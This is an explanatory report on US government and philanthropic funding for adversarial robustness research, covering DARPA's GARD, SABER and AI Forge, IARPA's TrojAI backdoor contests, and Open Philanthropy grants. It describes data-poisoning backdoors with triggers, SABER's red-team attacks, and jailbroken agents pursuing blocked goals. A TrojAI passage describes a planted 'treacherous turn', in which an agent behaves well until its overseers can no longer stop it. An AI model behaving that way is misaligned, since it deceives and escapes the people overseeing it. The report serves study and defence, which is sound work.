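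Better training methods seem to explain only a small part of the rise in robust accuracy. Lau and colleagues compared several methods on the same small network. Switching from plain adversarial training to TRADES raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.7% to 48.9%, and adding their own attack to TRADES raised it to 49.1%. That is still about 18 points below the 67% reached in 2023. Larger networks and extra training data probably account for most of the difference, although some later training methods may have helped more than those Lau's team tried. The 2024 record came from a study of how robustness grows with scale, and it owed more to computing power than to the ideas of GARD's teams.

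### Did GARD meet its three objectives?

DARPA had asked for a theory of what makes a system defensible, and these papers contain useful pieces of one. The best is Moayeri and colleagues' account of a harmful side effect of adversarial training, because it starts from simple equations and predicts fairly well how large networks behave. But it covers only that side effect of one defence, and Sulam and colleagues' proofs cover only one kind of model. An engineer could not use either to tell whether a new system could be defended.

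The research also produced no defence against broad classes of attack. Lau's method came closest, but it still misclassified more than three-quarters of the images when the attacker's limit was on the total change instead of on each pixel. Chiang and colleagues' certificates give much firmer guarantees, but only against patches up to a given size.

GARD's best work was on testing. The poisoning benchmark, the attacks that broke patch defences, the penalty for needless refusals and Intel's more realistic patches all corrected mistakes in how researchers had measured attacks or defences. Other funders also supported work of this kind. The study by Tramèr and colleagues, which did as much as any to improve testing, had support from the NSF, the charitable funder Open Philanthropy and several others, including DARPA, though the acknowledgements don't connect DARPA's contract with GARD.

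GARD arguably fell well short of its targets. DARPA wanted defences that recovered more than 95% of lost accuracy by the end of the programme, and none of these papers describes one. A supporter could reply that DARPA was funding basic research, where finding out why something is hard counts as a result. On this view, the targets were too ambitious for a field that had only one dependable defence in 2019, and GARD was worth the money because it replaced inflated claims with sounder ones.

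The case for GARD is stronger for theory and testing, where the papers changed what researchers had reason to believe, than for defences. Four years of research produced no broad defence. That doesn't prove none exists, and the papers identify particular obstacles without showing that they are insurmountable. Anyone who needed to protect a working system in 2024 would still have started with adversarial training, as in 2019, but with a better idea of how to test it and of its possible drawbacks.

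## How GARD ended and what DARPA funded next

GARD ended roughly on schedule. DARPA had told bidders to plan for 48 months from 1 December 2019, so the original term ended at the end of November 2023. DARPA let the three documented university awards run a few months longer, the last until 16 May 2024.

The Pentagon planned to wind down GARD in fiscal 2024 (October 2023 to September 2024) and pass its results to other parts of the department that year, according to budget documents reported by DefenseScoop. It requested no fiscal 2025 money for GARD because the work was finishing.

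GARD doesn't look like a cancelled programme. Its documented university awards ran past their planned end, and its testbed was still getting new releases in October 2023. The records of three awards can't rule out that DARPA dropped individual teams along the way. The zero in the 2025 request shows only that DARPA did what it normally does when a programme's time is up. It doesn't show that DARPA thought the research had failed, though professors who relied on the money to pay students lose it either way.

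### What DARPA said GARD had achieved

Matt Turek of DARPA described GARD's results in March 2024 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He said the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both physical attacks and noise added to data (CSIS transcript, *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD*, 2024). He gave no figures when he described the programme.

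His claim may well be true, but it is modest, because a state-of-the-art defence is only the best available and can still fail often. The record-holding model on the standard CIFAR-10 test that year misclassified more than a quarter of the images under attack.

Turek also said that DARPA had given "some" of GARD's tools to the CDAO, the central AI office that the Pentagon set up in 2022 to speed up adoption across the department. He expected that the tools could be customised for military needs. DARPA had earlier given the CDAO's predecessor software that detects faked images and video. It is unclear which GARD tools the CDAO received, apart from the successor to Armory, which one of the CDAO's projects helped to fund. It is also unclear whether anybody used the tools to protect a working military system.

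DARPA remained interested in AI. The White House's 2025 budget request contained nothing for GARD but included $310 million for AI Forward, the agency's initiative on trustworthy AI.

### SABER and the question of real attacks

In March 2025, ten months after the last of those university awards ended, DARPA announced Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). The office that had run GARD also ran SABER, and Nathaniel Bastian, a US Army lieutenant colonel, was its programme manager.

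GARD had looked for ways to make models resist attack, whereas SABER was meant to find out how much harm attacks would do to military machines in the field. In its call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), DARPA argued that researchers had mostly tested attacks under ideal conditions, usually assuming full access to the model and perfect control over its input. On a battlefield, the camera and its target both move, the light and weather change, and an enemy must first find a way to reach the system. DARPA regarded the published results as an upper limit on what attacks could do, and said that nobody knew how close to that limit a real attacker would get. GARD had done little to settle the question, because it excluded military systems.

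In slides with the same title as the announcement, Bastian (2025) said that no adequate tools existed for testing military AI under operational conditions. He illustrated the point with material from ART, the toolbox GARD had helped fund. ART was built for researchers who have a model on their own computer, not for soldiers testing a vehicle in a field, so his criticism is not necessarily a rebuke to GARD, whose tools Turek had praised only a year earlier.

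SABER's approach was to use a *red team*, a group that plays the enemy to find weaknesses. The Pentagon already had established procedures for testing cybersecurity with red teams. Bastian said in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that he wanted to create a lasting model for testing AI in the same way.

### Who does what

DARPA divided SABER among three groups:

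- Research teams, mostly outside government, develop ways of attacking AI. DARPA planned several contracts for this work and one more for combining the methods into a single toolkit.
- *Blue teams* provide military systems that they have already developed, and support the experiments.
- A government team plans the exercises, uses the researchers' tools against the blue teams' machines and measures the results. DARPA expected to draw its members from national laboratories and from research centres that work for the government.

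The research teams and the government team form the red team. They share everything with each other, but Bastian's plan includes two "tear lines", which separate information by who may see it. One is for classified information and the other is for controlled unclassified information, which the government restricts although it is not secret.

SABER's government team helps carry out the attacks and also judges how well they worked, so it has some reason to design exercises in which the attacks succeed. GARD avoided this weakness by using a separate evaluator.

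Each of the two exercises lasts nine months, with week-long experiments in months one, three, six and nine. In the first, a ground vehicle drives itself cross-country to a destination while the red team tries to slow it down. In the second, a small helicopter-like drone flies reconnaissance or strike missions without direct human control, and the red team tries to make the missions fail.

The vehicle will probably have cameras, thermal sensors, satellite positioning, lidar and radar, while the drone will probably have only ordinary and thermal cameras. Bastian argued that the two differ enough that methods that work on both would also work on other battlefield systems, though two machines are a small sample for that conclusion.

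The red team may combine physical objects, adversarial examples, hacking and electronic warfare, but the harm must come from the AI making a mistake. For example, misleading the software that tells a vehicle where to steer counts, but taking over the steering directly doesn't. The red team gets no passwords or model weights in advance. According to DARPA's SABER *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the exercises will test several levels of access to see how much difference inside knowledge makes. GARD had excluded ordinary cybersecurity, so it could not study how an attacker would obtain a model.

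### How SABER scores an attack

DARPA measures the red team's effectiveness, *R*, with one formula:

$$R=\frac{1}{\theta_P P+\theta_T T+\theta_C C}$$

*P* is the share of its normal performance that the machine keeps under attack. *T* is the time it takes to prepare and deliver the attack, and *C* is the attack's cost. Both are on a scale from 0 to 1, which DARPA planned to set after the first experiment in each exercise. The three θs are weights that sum to 1 and reflect how much each quantity matters in a given situation. *R* is high when a quick, cheap attack leaves the machine working badly.

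Suppose performance has a weight of 0.5, and time and cost have 0.25 each. The vehicle normally averages 20 km/h, and the first attack slows it to 16 km/h, so *P* is 0.8. If *T* is 0.6 and *C* is 0.4, then

$$R=\frac{1}{0.5\times0.8+0.25\times0.6+0.25\times0.4}=\frac{1}{0.65}\approx1.54$$

This first result is the baseline. DARPA expected *R* to be 10% above it by month three, 20% by month six and 40% by month nine. In the example, those targets are 1.69, 1.85 and 2.15.

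The red team could reach 2.15 by slowing the vehicle to about 8.6 km/h with the same time and cost, or by leaving the speed at 16 km/h and making the attack about three-quarters faster and cheaper. DARPA wanted the formula to allow such trade-offs, which make military sense because an enemy can repeat a cheap attack many times. But a higher *R* does not necessarily mean that the red team has got better at stopping the vehicle.

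The formula can even give a high score to doing nothing. With no attack, *P* is 1 and *T* and *C* are 0, so *R* is 1/0.5, or 2. That is 30% above the baseline and beats the target for month six. DARPA would presumably not count this as an attack, but a weak attack with *T* and *C* close to 0 would score nearly as well. Giving performance enough weight fixes this. With a weight of 0.8 for performance and 0.1 for each of the others, doing nothing scores 1.25 and the original attack scores 1.35. The score is therefore hard to interpret unless DARPA also publishes the weights and the values of *P*, *T* and *C*.

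Bastian's slides calculate *P* from the drone's failure rate under attack. This looks like a slip, because *R* would then fall as the attacks improved. The example above follows the definition in the announcement.

The targets have the same flaw as GARD's DIBD, since both depend on the baseline. If the red team does badly in month one, a 40% improvement is easy to reach. But SABER counts the attacker's time and money in the main score, which GARD treated as secondary measures.

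### What changed for universities

Turek had described DARPA's investments as ranging from funding a new research community around a militarily important problem to building something new and getting it to soldiers as quickly as possible. GARD was close to the first, and SABER is much closer to the second.

| | GARD | SABER |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Theory, defences and tests of defences | Attacks and a method for testing military systems |
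| Systems | No military systems or data | Autonomous ground vehicle and drone |
| Planned length | 48 months | 24 months |
| Publication | No restrictions expected on fundamental research | DARPA must approve each paper before the researchers submit it |
| Types of award | Contracts, grants, cooperative agreements and other transactions | Contracts and other transactions |
| Budget category | Basic research | Not given in the announcement |

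DARPA calls SABER "non-fundamental research", which refers to how freely researchers can publish and is not a budget category. SABER is almost certainly not basic research in the budget sense either, because building a toolkit and trying it on military vehicles is much closer to applied research or advanced technology development.

SABER excludes the kind of defensive work that most GARD teams did. When a bidder asked whether the programme covered defence as well as attack, DARPA replied that it "is not interested in defense". The red team will tell the blue teams what it found, but the programme does not include making their machines more robust. The published plan also includes no test of whether GARD's defences would protect either machine.

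The security rules are a second obstacle. The organisation leading a bid must be American and able to store secret information, and at least three of its managers must be US citizens with clearances. Everyone who attends an exercise also needs a clearance. A university can join as a subcontractor, and its foreign students can take part if they are permanent residents, but it must keep them away from anything classified. Many American computer science groups depend on students with temporary visas, who would be excluded.

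Even an American student with a clearance would be taking a risk, because doctoral students need published papers to finish their degrees and find jobs. A paper waiting for DARPA's approval can miss the fixed deadlines of the main machine-learning conferences, and DARPA can refuse permission to publish it. All three documented GARD awards to universities were cooperative agreements, a type of award that SABER doesn't offer.

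Universities can still take part in some ways. DARPA expected that researchers could do much unclassified work between the experiments, and it set no quotas for companies or academics. It also said the government team might include University Affiliated Research Centers, which are university laboratories that do long-term work for the Pentagon. These arrangements suit professional research staff better than they suit a professor with a small group of doctoral students.

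Through SABER, DARPA continued to fund robustness research on *discriminative* AI, which interprets data, for instance by finding a vehicle in a picture. The programme excludes *generative* AI, which produces text or images. When asked about language models, DARPA said they were out of scope and told bidders to expect a small model on board the drone. It said it chose discriminative models because they would soon be in wide use in military systems.

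### SABER's contracts and progress

SABER started later than planned. DARPA extended the deadline for proposals from 6 May to 3 June 2025 and told bidders to expect a start in early November, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Deadline extended on project to determine vulnerability of military AI systems* (2025). The first documented contracts date from February 2026.

HigherGov lists a contract worth up to $4,699,075 for Lockheed Martin (*HR001126CE029*) and another worth up to $3,888,370 for BAE Systems. In May, Kitware (2026), a software research company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks with help from a company that specialises in autonomous systems. Kitware also describes the work as protecting against attacks, but this is true only in that knowing about a weakness may help someone fix it.

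The three contracts all went to companies and total about $12.6 million. GARD's three documented university awards totalled slightly less, at $11.0 million over more than four years. The list of contracts may be incomplete, and it is unclear who won the contract to build the toolkit.

DARPA planned four months of preparation before the first exercise. If the 24 months began in February 2026, the ground vehicle exercise started in June and will end in February 2027, and the drone exercise will end in November 2027. On that schedule, the red team would have completed three of its eight experiments by December 2026. No results are public, and the programme's secrecy rules may prevent many from ever being published.

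### AI Forge brings universities back

In 2026 DARPA returned to open research on defences with a programme called AI Forge. DARPA developed it with the NSF, in collaboration with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that works on AI testing and standards. The White House had called for such a programme in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. Its research agenda, *AI Forge* (2026), covers interpretability (understanding how models reach their answers), keeping AI systems under human control, and adversarial robustness.

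The robustness part lists five problems, two of which directly continue GARD's work. One is making models resistant to poisoned training data. The other is finding trustworthy ways to measure robustness, including standard measures of "performance under adaptive attack". GARD's original rules had left little room for such attacks.

The other three problems reflect how much AI has changed since 2019. Researchers are to defend systems against attackers who use AI to probe them thousands of times a second, protect groups of AI agents when an enemy has taken over some of them, and secure models that keep learning after they enter service. DARPA noted that attackers now exploit generative models and the tools agents use, as well as making small changes to data.

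Poisoning has also become harder to prevent. GARD's researchers typically assumed that an attacker could alter a fixed share of the training data. DARPA now thinks it is probably impossible to guarantee the integrity of internet-scale data, and warns that a small number of bad files can be enough to plant a backdoor, however large the dataset. It therefore wants methods that limit the damage from poisoned data that nobody can find.

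AI Forge suits universities much better than SABER does. Universities lead the projects and get access to computing power and models on the scale that leading AI companies use. Participants are to share the results with one another, preferably under open-source licences, according to EverGlade's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative for University-Led National Security AI*. DARPA received nearly 130 responses when it asked universities what they could contribute, according to its programme page, *AI Forge*.

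The awards are short, though. In its request for information, DARPA described projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year, with several awards each year. Even the smallest would provide at least as much money per year as Maryland received from GARD, which was about $700,000. At the earlier estimate of $90,000 per student-year, $750,000 would pay for eight students for one year. None of them could complete a doctorate in that time, so their professor would have to find other funding for the remaining years.

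DARPA also planned to revise the agenda every six months. By October 2026 the site for participants, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, showed a second version, with nine problems instead of the original fifteen and a fourth subject, AI assurance. Robustness went from five problems to two: keeping systems working against attackers who adapt, and restoring them after an attack. Poisoning and the measurement of robustness no longer had their own headings. Frequent revision makes sense when AI is changing so fast, but it makes it hard for a professor to plan a student's five-year doctorate around the agenda.

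It is too early to judge the research. In August 2026 the forum's site, described in GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. The last of GARD's documented university awards had ended more than two years earlier.

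## Other government grants for robustness research

Other US government programmes also funded adversarial robustness research while GARD ran. The NSF supported a research centre on the security of machine learning. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran the TrojAI programme on hidden backdoors in AI models. DARPA also ran Assured Autonomy, on the safety of machines that learn, and funded a smaller effort to trace attacks to their source.

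| Funding | Money | Planned length | Who chose the question | How the funder judged results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARD | Roughly $63–85 million (estimate) | 4 years | DARPA | Accuracy restored under attack |
| NSF centre | $9.98 million | 5 years | The professors | No numerical targets in the award summary |
| TrojAI | Total not established | 2 years, later extended | IARPA | Backdoors found in hidden test models |
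| Assured Autonomy | $58.8 million for fiscal 2018–2020 | Not established | DARPA | Trials on autonomous machines |
| Maryland's attack-tracing award | $971,000 | 2 years | DARPA set the topic | Not established |

The programmes closest to GARD wound down at about the same time as GARD. GARD's last documented university award ended in May 2024, TrojAI's last test models date from December 2024, and the NSF centre's last documented award was due to end in September 2026. A group that lost its GARD money couldn't count on either of the other two to replace it.

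### The NSF's centre

The Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning began in October 2018, more than a year before GARD's first awards. Patrick McDaniel of Penn State led it, with six other professors from Stanford, Berkeley, Wisconsin, Virginia and the University of California, San Diego. According to Penn State, the NSF gave it $9.98 million for five years.

HigherGov's *End-to-end trustworthiness of machine-learning systems* lists three lines of research that the professors proposed. The first was defending trained models against altered inputs, including ways to measure robustness and the cost of an attack. The second was developing training methods that withstand tampered data. GARD addressed much the same problems as these two. The third was studying the abuse of machine learning, such as generating fake content, and the theft of models by people who can query them.

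The summary doesn't mention images or language models, and its wording is broad enough that a professor could have moved from one to the other without asking for a new grant. The third line already covered generative models in 2018. GARD's teams had less freedom because DARPA required every team that built defences to work on still images and scored them on that work.

The centre also provided more money per professor than Maryland's GARD award. An even split would give each of the centre's seven professors about $285,000 a year, compared with about $116,000 for each of Maryland's six. The real shares were probably uneven, but the gap is large. The centre's five-year term also suited doctoral students, since someone who started in autumn 2018 could have finished before the money was due to run out.

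In practice the money lasted longer. CPS-VO's *End-to-End Trustworthiness of Machine-Learning Systems*, a page on a website for NSF-funded researchers, gives September 2023 as the end of Virginia's share. Wisconsin's award of $3,366,846 started in October 2022, and the NSF later moved its end date from September 2024 to September 2026. That award has the same title and purpose as the original, so it is probably part of the $9.98 million.

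Few professors get a grant this large. UC San Diego's *$10M Grant from NSF Establishes Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning* reports that the centre was part of the NSF's Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace programme, which announced more than 225 new projects worth $78.2 million at the time. Excluding the centre, the average project received about $300,000 in total, enough to fund one student for a little over three years at the earlier estimate of $90,000 per student-year. The projects also covered cryptography, network security and privacy, so only some of the money went to machine learning.

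### DARPA's neighbouring programmes

Assured Autonomy covered some of the general robustness work that DARPA excluded from GARD. It aimed to guarantee that vehicles and other machines controlled by machine learning behave safely in uncertain surroundings.

DARPA listed $15.7 million for Assured Autonomy in fiscal 2018 and $17.5 million in 2019. It requested $25.6 million for 2020, almost 50% more than it requested for GARD that year. DARPA classed Assured Autonomy as applied research, one step closer to use than GARD, and planned to try the methods on several autonomous machines of interest to the military.

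Its researchers worked on three kinds of tool. *Formal verification* proves mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement, for example that a vehicle never leaves its lane under given conditions. *Monitors* run alongside the system and warn when its surroundings no longer resemble its training data. An *assurance case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use, and DARPA wanted software that would update the argument as the system learned.

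These tools would help only partly against the attacks GARD addresses. A monitor might notice fog or snow but miss a change of a few brightness steps per pixel, because the attacked picture still looks like the training data. Verification could in principle cover such changes if the requirement included them. DARPA's description of the programme mentions neither attackers nor language models.

The attack-tracing award went to Soheil Feizi's team at Maryland and Johns Hopkins, as part of an effort called Reverse Engineering of Deceptions. The aim was to examine an attacked input and work out which software had produced it. According to the University of Maryland, the team planned to extract a "signature" from each attack, group attacks with similar signatures, and flag any that matched nothing seen before. A defender could then judge how sophisticated the attacker was and which defence to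 use next time. The method would not by itself give the right label for the attacked picture.

### TrojAI and the outsourced model

IARPA briefed possible bidders on TrojAI in February 2019, the month DARPA announced GARD. The U.S. Army Research Office issued the call for proposals in May, in its *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019).

The call gives the example of an attacker who secretly adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to a traffic-sign classifier's training data, labelled as speed limit signs. The classifier works normally until the attacker puts a yellow sticky note on a real stop sign, which it then classifies as a speed limit sign. The note is the *trigger*, and IARPA calls the backdoor a Trojan.

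GARD's researchers also worked on backdoors, but mostly studied the training process. IARPA assumed that the user had bought or downloaded a finished model and couldn't see how it was trained. The user would have the model's weights and perhaps a few clean examples, and would need software to judge whether the model was safe. This was realistic, since many organisations start from a model that somebody else has published.

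IARPA set no budget in the call but gave a staffing level for the whole programme: 8 to 10 senior researchers working one day a week, and 16 to 20 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. At $90,000 each, the students and postdocs would cost $1.4 million to $1.8 million a year. Even with the senior staff and computing added, TrojAI's research teams would have cost far less than GARD, for which DARPA requested $17.2 million in 2020 alone. This comparison excludes the separate teams that tested TrojAI's software.

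IARPA told the teams to work together by holding a weekly joint call, sharing a messaging channel that IARPA planned to make public afterwards, and posting their code under a licence that let anyone use it. Bidders invited to write full proposals also received each other's short papers, without the budgets, in case they wanted to team up.

IARPA's *TrojAI* page lists the four main recipients as the chip designer Arm, the defence contractor Peraton and two research institutes, SRI International and the International Computer Science Institute. No university led a team, but researchers from at least seven universities, including Purdue, Boston University and Stony Brook, worked under the main recipients. IARPA planned the programme for two years and extended it in 2022.

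### How the challenge rounds worked

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes a series of contests run mainly by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency.

1. The testers trained many models for one task and planted backdoors in about half of them.
2. They published some of the models, marked as clean or backdoored, so that the teams could develop detectors.
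3. Each team packed its detector into a container and sent it to NIST, which ran it on models that nobody outside the test group had seen. The detector had no internet access and no human help.
4. For each model, the detector gave a probability that it contained a backdoor. NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard, and a team could try again about every 12 hours.
5. In most rounds, the testers kept back another set of models to check whether a team had merely tuned its detector to the test by trying many times.

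The first round, in June 2020, had 1,000 public models, 100 test models and 100 in reserve, all image classifiers. In later rounds the teams had fewer examples to learn from, sometimes just one clean model and one backdoored one. By the end the testers had built 19,264 models.

| Kind of model | Sets | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Text, such as judging whether a review is positive | 6 | 6,882 |
| Image classification | 6 | 6,790 |
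| Cybersecurity, such as spotting malware | 6 | 2,568 |
| Agents that learn by trial and error | 4 | 1,912 |
| Object detection | 2 | 918 |
| Large language models | 3 | 194 |

TrojAI moved away from images much sooner than GARD, with its first text round in March 2021. It could not begin work on large language models until Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in 2023, and it held its first round on them in April 2024. IARPA had also planned to test audio models but never did.

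TrojAI's tests were more trustworthy than most in the field because the models were hidden, so no team could adjust its method to the answers. Scoring was also easier than in GARD, whose evaluators had to attack each defence well to get a meaningful score. TrojAI's testers knew the right answer for every model because they had planted the backdoors themselves.

Anyone could enter the contests, but Reese and colleagues admit that they had hoped for more involvement from outside researchers. In AFCEA's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, the programme's manager argued that TrojAI was affecting related science before it finished.

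The testers also ran a side experiment on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until its overseers can no longer stop it. They trained agents in simple simulated worlds where such a turn would benefit them. None of the agents learned to do this on their own, but the testers could easily plant similar behaviour by poisoning the training.

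### A score that rewarded caution

TrojAI's first scoring rule was the *log score*, also called cross-entropy. If a detector gives a probability *p* that a model has a backdoor, its score for that model is

$$-\big[\,y\ln p+(1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\big]$$

where *y* is 1 if the model has a backdoor and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.693, and IARPA's target was half of that, 0.347. A detector that gave the right answer a probability of 71% every time would just reach it.

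This target was sounder than GARD's DIBD because it compared each detector with guessing, which never changes, rather than with a standard defence that might be very weak. But it also measured how well a detector's confidence matched its accuracy, which IARPA cared about less than whether it sorted the models correctly. A detector that is right about nine models in ten scores 0.325 and passes if it always reports 90% confidence, but scores 0.470 and fails if it always reports 99%, even though it sorts the models in the same way. If it always reports 100%, a single mistake makes its score infinitely bad.

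The teams soon learned to cap their detectors' confidence, and they spent a lot of time adjusting probabilities when they could have been looking for backdoors. IARPA eventually switched its main measure to the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

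AUC ignores how rare backdoors are. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, which is consistent with an AUC of about 0.96. If 20 models in 1,000 have backdoors, it raises 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones. IARPA had considered rounds with backdoors in 2% of the models, but about half of the models across the programme had them. The published scores are therefore a poor guide to how useful the detectors would be to someone checking ordinary downloaded models.

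### Two ways to find a backdoor

The teams settled on two main methods. One of them, *weight analysis*, uses only the numbers inside the model. A program calculates simple statistics for each layer, such as the largest and average weights, and learns from labelled examples which patterns are associated with backdoors. It is usually fast because it doesn't have to run the model.

The International Computer Science Institute's version had an AUC of 0.99 on small malware detectors and took about ten minutes to check the whole set. On object detectors, which are much larger, its AUC was 0.75 and it took 34 hours. Reese and colleagues think backdoors are harder to detect in large models because many tiny changes can add up to a strong effect. They caution that larger models also produce more statistics to learn from, which makes the detector harder to train with few examples.

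*Trigger inversion* looks for a small pattern that makes the model give a chosen label to almost any input. If one label needs a much smaller pattern than the others, the model probably has a backdoor. The search takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the most successful method in the contests, especially as models grew.

Adversarial examples, the problem GARD addressed, also complicate trigger inversion. A patch can fool a clean model, so finding a pattern that works doesn't prove that anybody planted it. IARPA foresaw this and had the testers train their models, where possible, with the latest defences against adversarial examples, to make such accidental patterns rarer. False alarms were still a persistent problem. Some came from what the final report calls "natural Trojans", shortcuts that a model learns from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass.

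These counted as mistakes in the contest, but a user might not see them that way, because an attacker can exploit natural weaknesses as well as planted ones. TrojAI's experience suggests that adversarial robustness and backdoor detection are hard to study separately, though DARPA and IARPA funded them through separate programmes.

The detectors also didn't transfer well. Teams often tuned them to the details of one round, and a method that worked on images needed a lot of new work before it could handle text. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from the same team, presumably because detectors from different teams made different mistakes.

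### Language models and removal

In the first round on large language models, four teams had detectors with a perfect AUC of 1. The test had only 12 models, and every planted trigger in the backdoored ones had to work more than 95% of the time. When testers later tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst was no better than guessing. This is a serious gap because an attacker who can try a trigger many times may not need it to work every time. Weak backdoors had much less effect on detectors for an earlier set of text models, which typically lost less than 0.05 in AUC.

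Reese and colleagues describe large language models as a "security crisis". There are too many possible trigger phrases to search through, and researchers including one of TrojAI's own testers have shown that a trigger can be a general topic, such as computer science, with no fixed wording. The models in TrojAI had at most 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the programme didn't test models that reason at length or act as agents.

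From 2024 the teams also tried to remove backdoors, since throwing away an expensive model is wasteful. NIST scored them on what it called *fidelity*:

$$\text{Fidelity}=\frac{A_{\text{before}}-A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{C_{\text{after}}}{C_{\text{before}}}$$

*A* is how often the trigger works, and *C* is the model's accuracy on normal inputs or, for language models, its score on a general knowledge test. If a repair cuts the trigger's success from 100% to 20% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. Unlike GARD's two ratios, this measure counts the harm a defence does when nobody is attacking.

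On language models, the best of seven entries scored 0.52. The sample program that NIST gave teams to show them how to package their software apparently came third, with 0.45. Some methods scored well elsewhere, but Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet be sure they have completely removed a backdoor.

They expected other DARPA and IARPA programmes to continue the work, though the second version of AI Forge's agenda had no separate heading for poisoning.

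## Philanthropic money and its move to language models

DARPA and IARPA funded robustness research because an enemy might attack AI systems the government relied on. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, worried more about AI that might do great harm with no enemy involved. It still gave about $6.4 million to university researchers who studied how to fool machine-learning models, and much of their work was on image classifiers.

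### Image classifiers as a stand-in for later AI

Open Philanthropy gave Stanford $100,000 for Dan Boneh and his doctoral student Florian Tramèr, who led the study that broke thirteen defences. Part of its reasoning was that research on machine-learning security, which tests how models perform in the worst case, was a promising way to make sure they were "doing the right thing". It also considered Tramèr a very strong student and wanted to nudge the field in a useful direction.

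That is only part of an argument. In full, it probably runs like this:

1. A very capable AI system could do great harm even if it misbehaved only rarely, so good behaviour on average isn't enough.
2. Ordinary training produces good behaviour on average. Adversarial examples prove that it can leave bad failures very close to inputs the model handles well.
3. Later systems will also learn from examples, by similar methods, so they will probably have the same weakness.
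4. Researchers can already measure the weakness in image classifiers, because each picture has a correct label and the limit on the attacker is a number.
5. What they learn about finding and repairing the weakness will carry over to later systems.

Catherine Olsson, who later investigated many of the robustness grants for Open Philanthropy, defended the second step. Writing as catherio (2019) in *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models*, she called adversarial examples a "proof of concept" and argued that a system isn't safe if its safety depends on its classifier never making an obvious mistake. She found most of the usual reasons for worrying about these examples "overly literal", but thought the problem was worth studying even if criminals never used them.

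Nicholas Carlini made a similar point in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He said that an attack that makes a classifier label a picture of a cat as guacamole is no real threat but is "pointing to something fundamental" about all machine-learning models.

The third and fifth steps are easier to doubt. Open Philanthropy feared an AI that would be good at pursuing a goal nobody had given it, whereas a classifier that mistakes a cat for guacamole is failing at its task. When Olsson shared her post with AI safety researchers, under the title *Unsolved research problems vs real world threat models*, one commenter understood why optimising an imperfect measure of success is risky but couldn't see what small pixel changes had to do with that, "beyond general handwaving about the deficiencies of machine learning".

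Some of GARD's own research supports the objection. Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarial training can make a classifier rely more on the background of a picture, so a model that resists small changes to an image isn't necessarily reliable in general.

*Jailbreaks*, inputs that get a language model to do something its developers trained it to refuse, provide the best reply. Language models are far more capable than the classifiers of 2014, yet they still fail on inputs chosen to defeat them, as the third step predicts. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025) cites experiments in which jailbroken *agents*, models that take actions as well as write text, competently pursued goals that their developers had tried to block.

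Jailbreaks don't fully answer the objection, because the harmful goal comes from the user, not the model. They also do little to support the fifth step. By 2025 Open Philanthropy had concluded that adversarial training "generalizes poorly and degrades general capabilities" when applied to language models. Work on image classifiers was therefore useful for understanding the problem but much less useful for solving it.

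### The robustness grants

Open Philanthropy made most of its robustness grants in about 2021 and 2022, while GARD was running. Its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation Good Ventures, lists four from August 2021 alone. Two were identical three-year grants to Stanford, described in Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University Adversarial Robustness Research Dimitris Tsipras* and Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — Adversarial Robustness Research (Shibani Santurkar)*. A third also covered how models perform on data unlike their training data, according to Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research*.

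A professor who changed jobs could take the grant money along. Good Ventures' *Arizona State University — Adversarial Robustness Research* reports that Chaowei Xiao moved to Wisconsin with $180,707 of his $200,000 grant unspent. The smaller grants mostly paid for students. Good Ventures' *University of California Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research (2023)* describes a grant of $114,000 for the salaries and other costs of two graduate students.

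| University | Researcher | Sum | Term | Award date | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Aleksander Mądry | $1,430,000 | 3 years | Not stated | Good Ventures |
| Washington | Ludwig Schmidt | $730,000 | 3 years | Not stated | Open Philanthropy |
| Tübingen | Wieland Brendel | $590,000 | 3 years | Not stated | Open Philanthropy |
| Tübingen | Matthias Bethge | $575,000 | Not stated | Not stated | Open Philanthropy |
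| Carnegie Mellon | Aditi Raghunathan | $343,235 | 3 years | After August 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
| Stanford | Dimitris Tsipras | $330,792 | 3 years | August 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
| Stanford | Shibani Santurkar | $330,792 | 3 years | August 2021 | Longterm Wiki |
| Carnegie Mellon | Zico Kolter | $330,000 | 3 years | Not stated | Good Ventures |
| Berkeley | David Wagner | $330,000 | 3 years | Not stated | Open Philanthropy |
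| Southern California | Robin Jia | $320,000 | 3 years | August 2021 | Good Ventures |
| Tübingen | Matthias Hein | $300,000 | 3 years | Not stated | Open Philanthropy |
| UC Santa Cruz | Cihang Xie | $265,000 | 3 years | January 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
| Arizona State | Chaowei Xiao | $200,000 | 3 years | August 2022 | Good Ventures |
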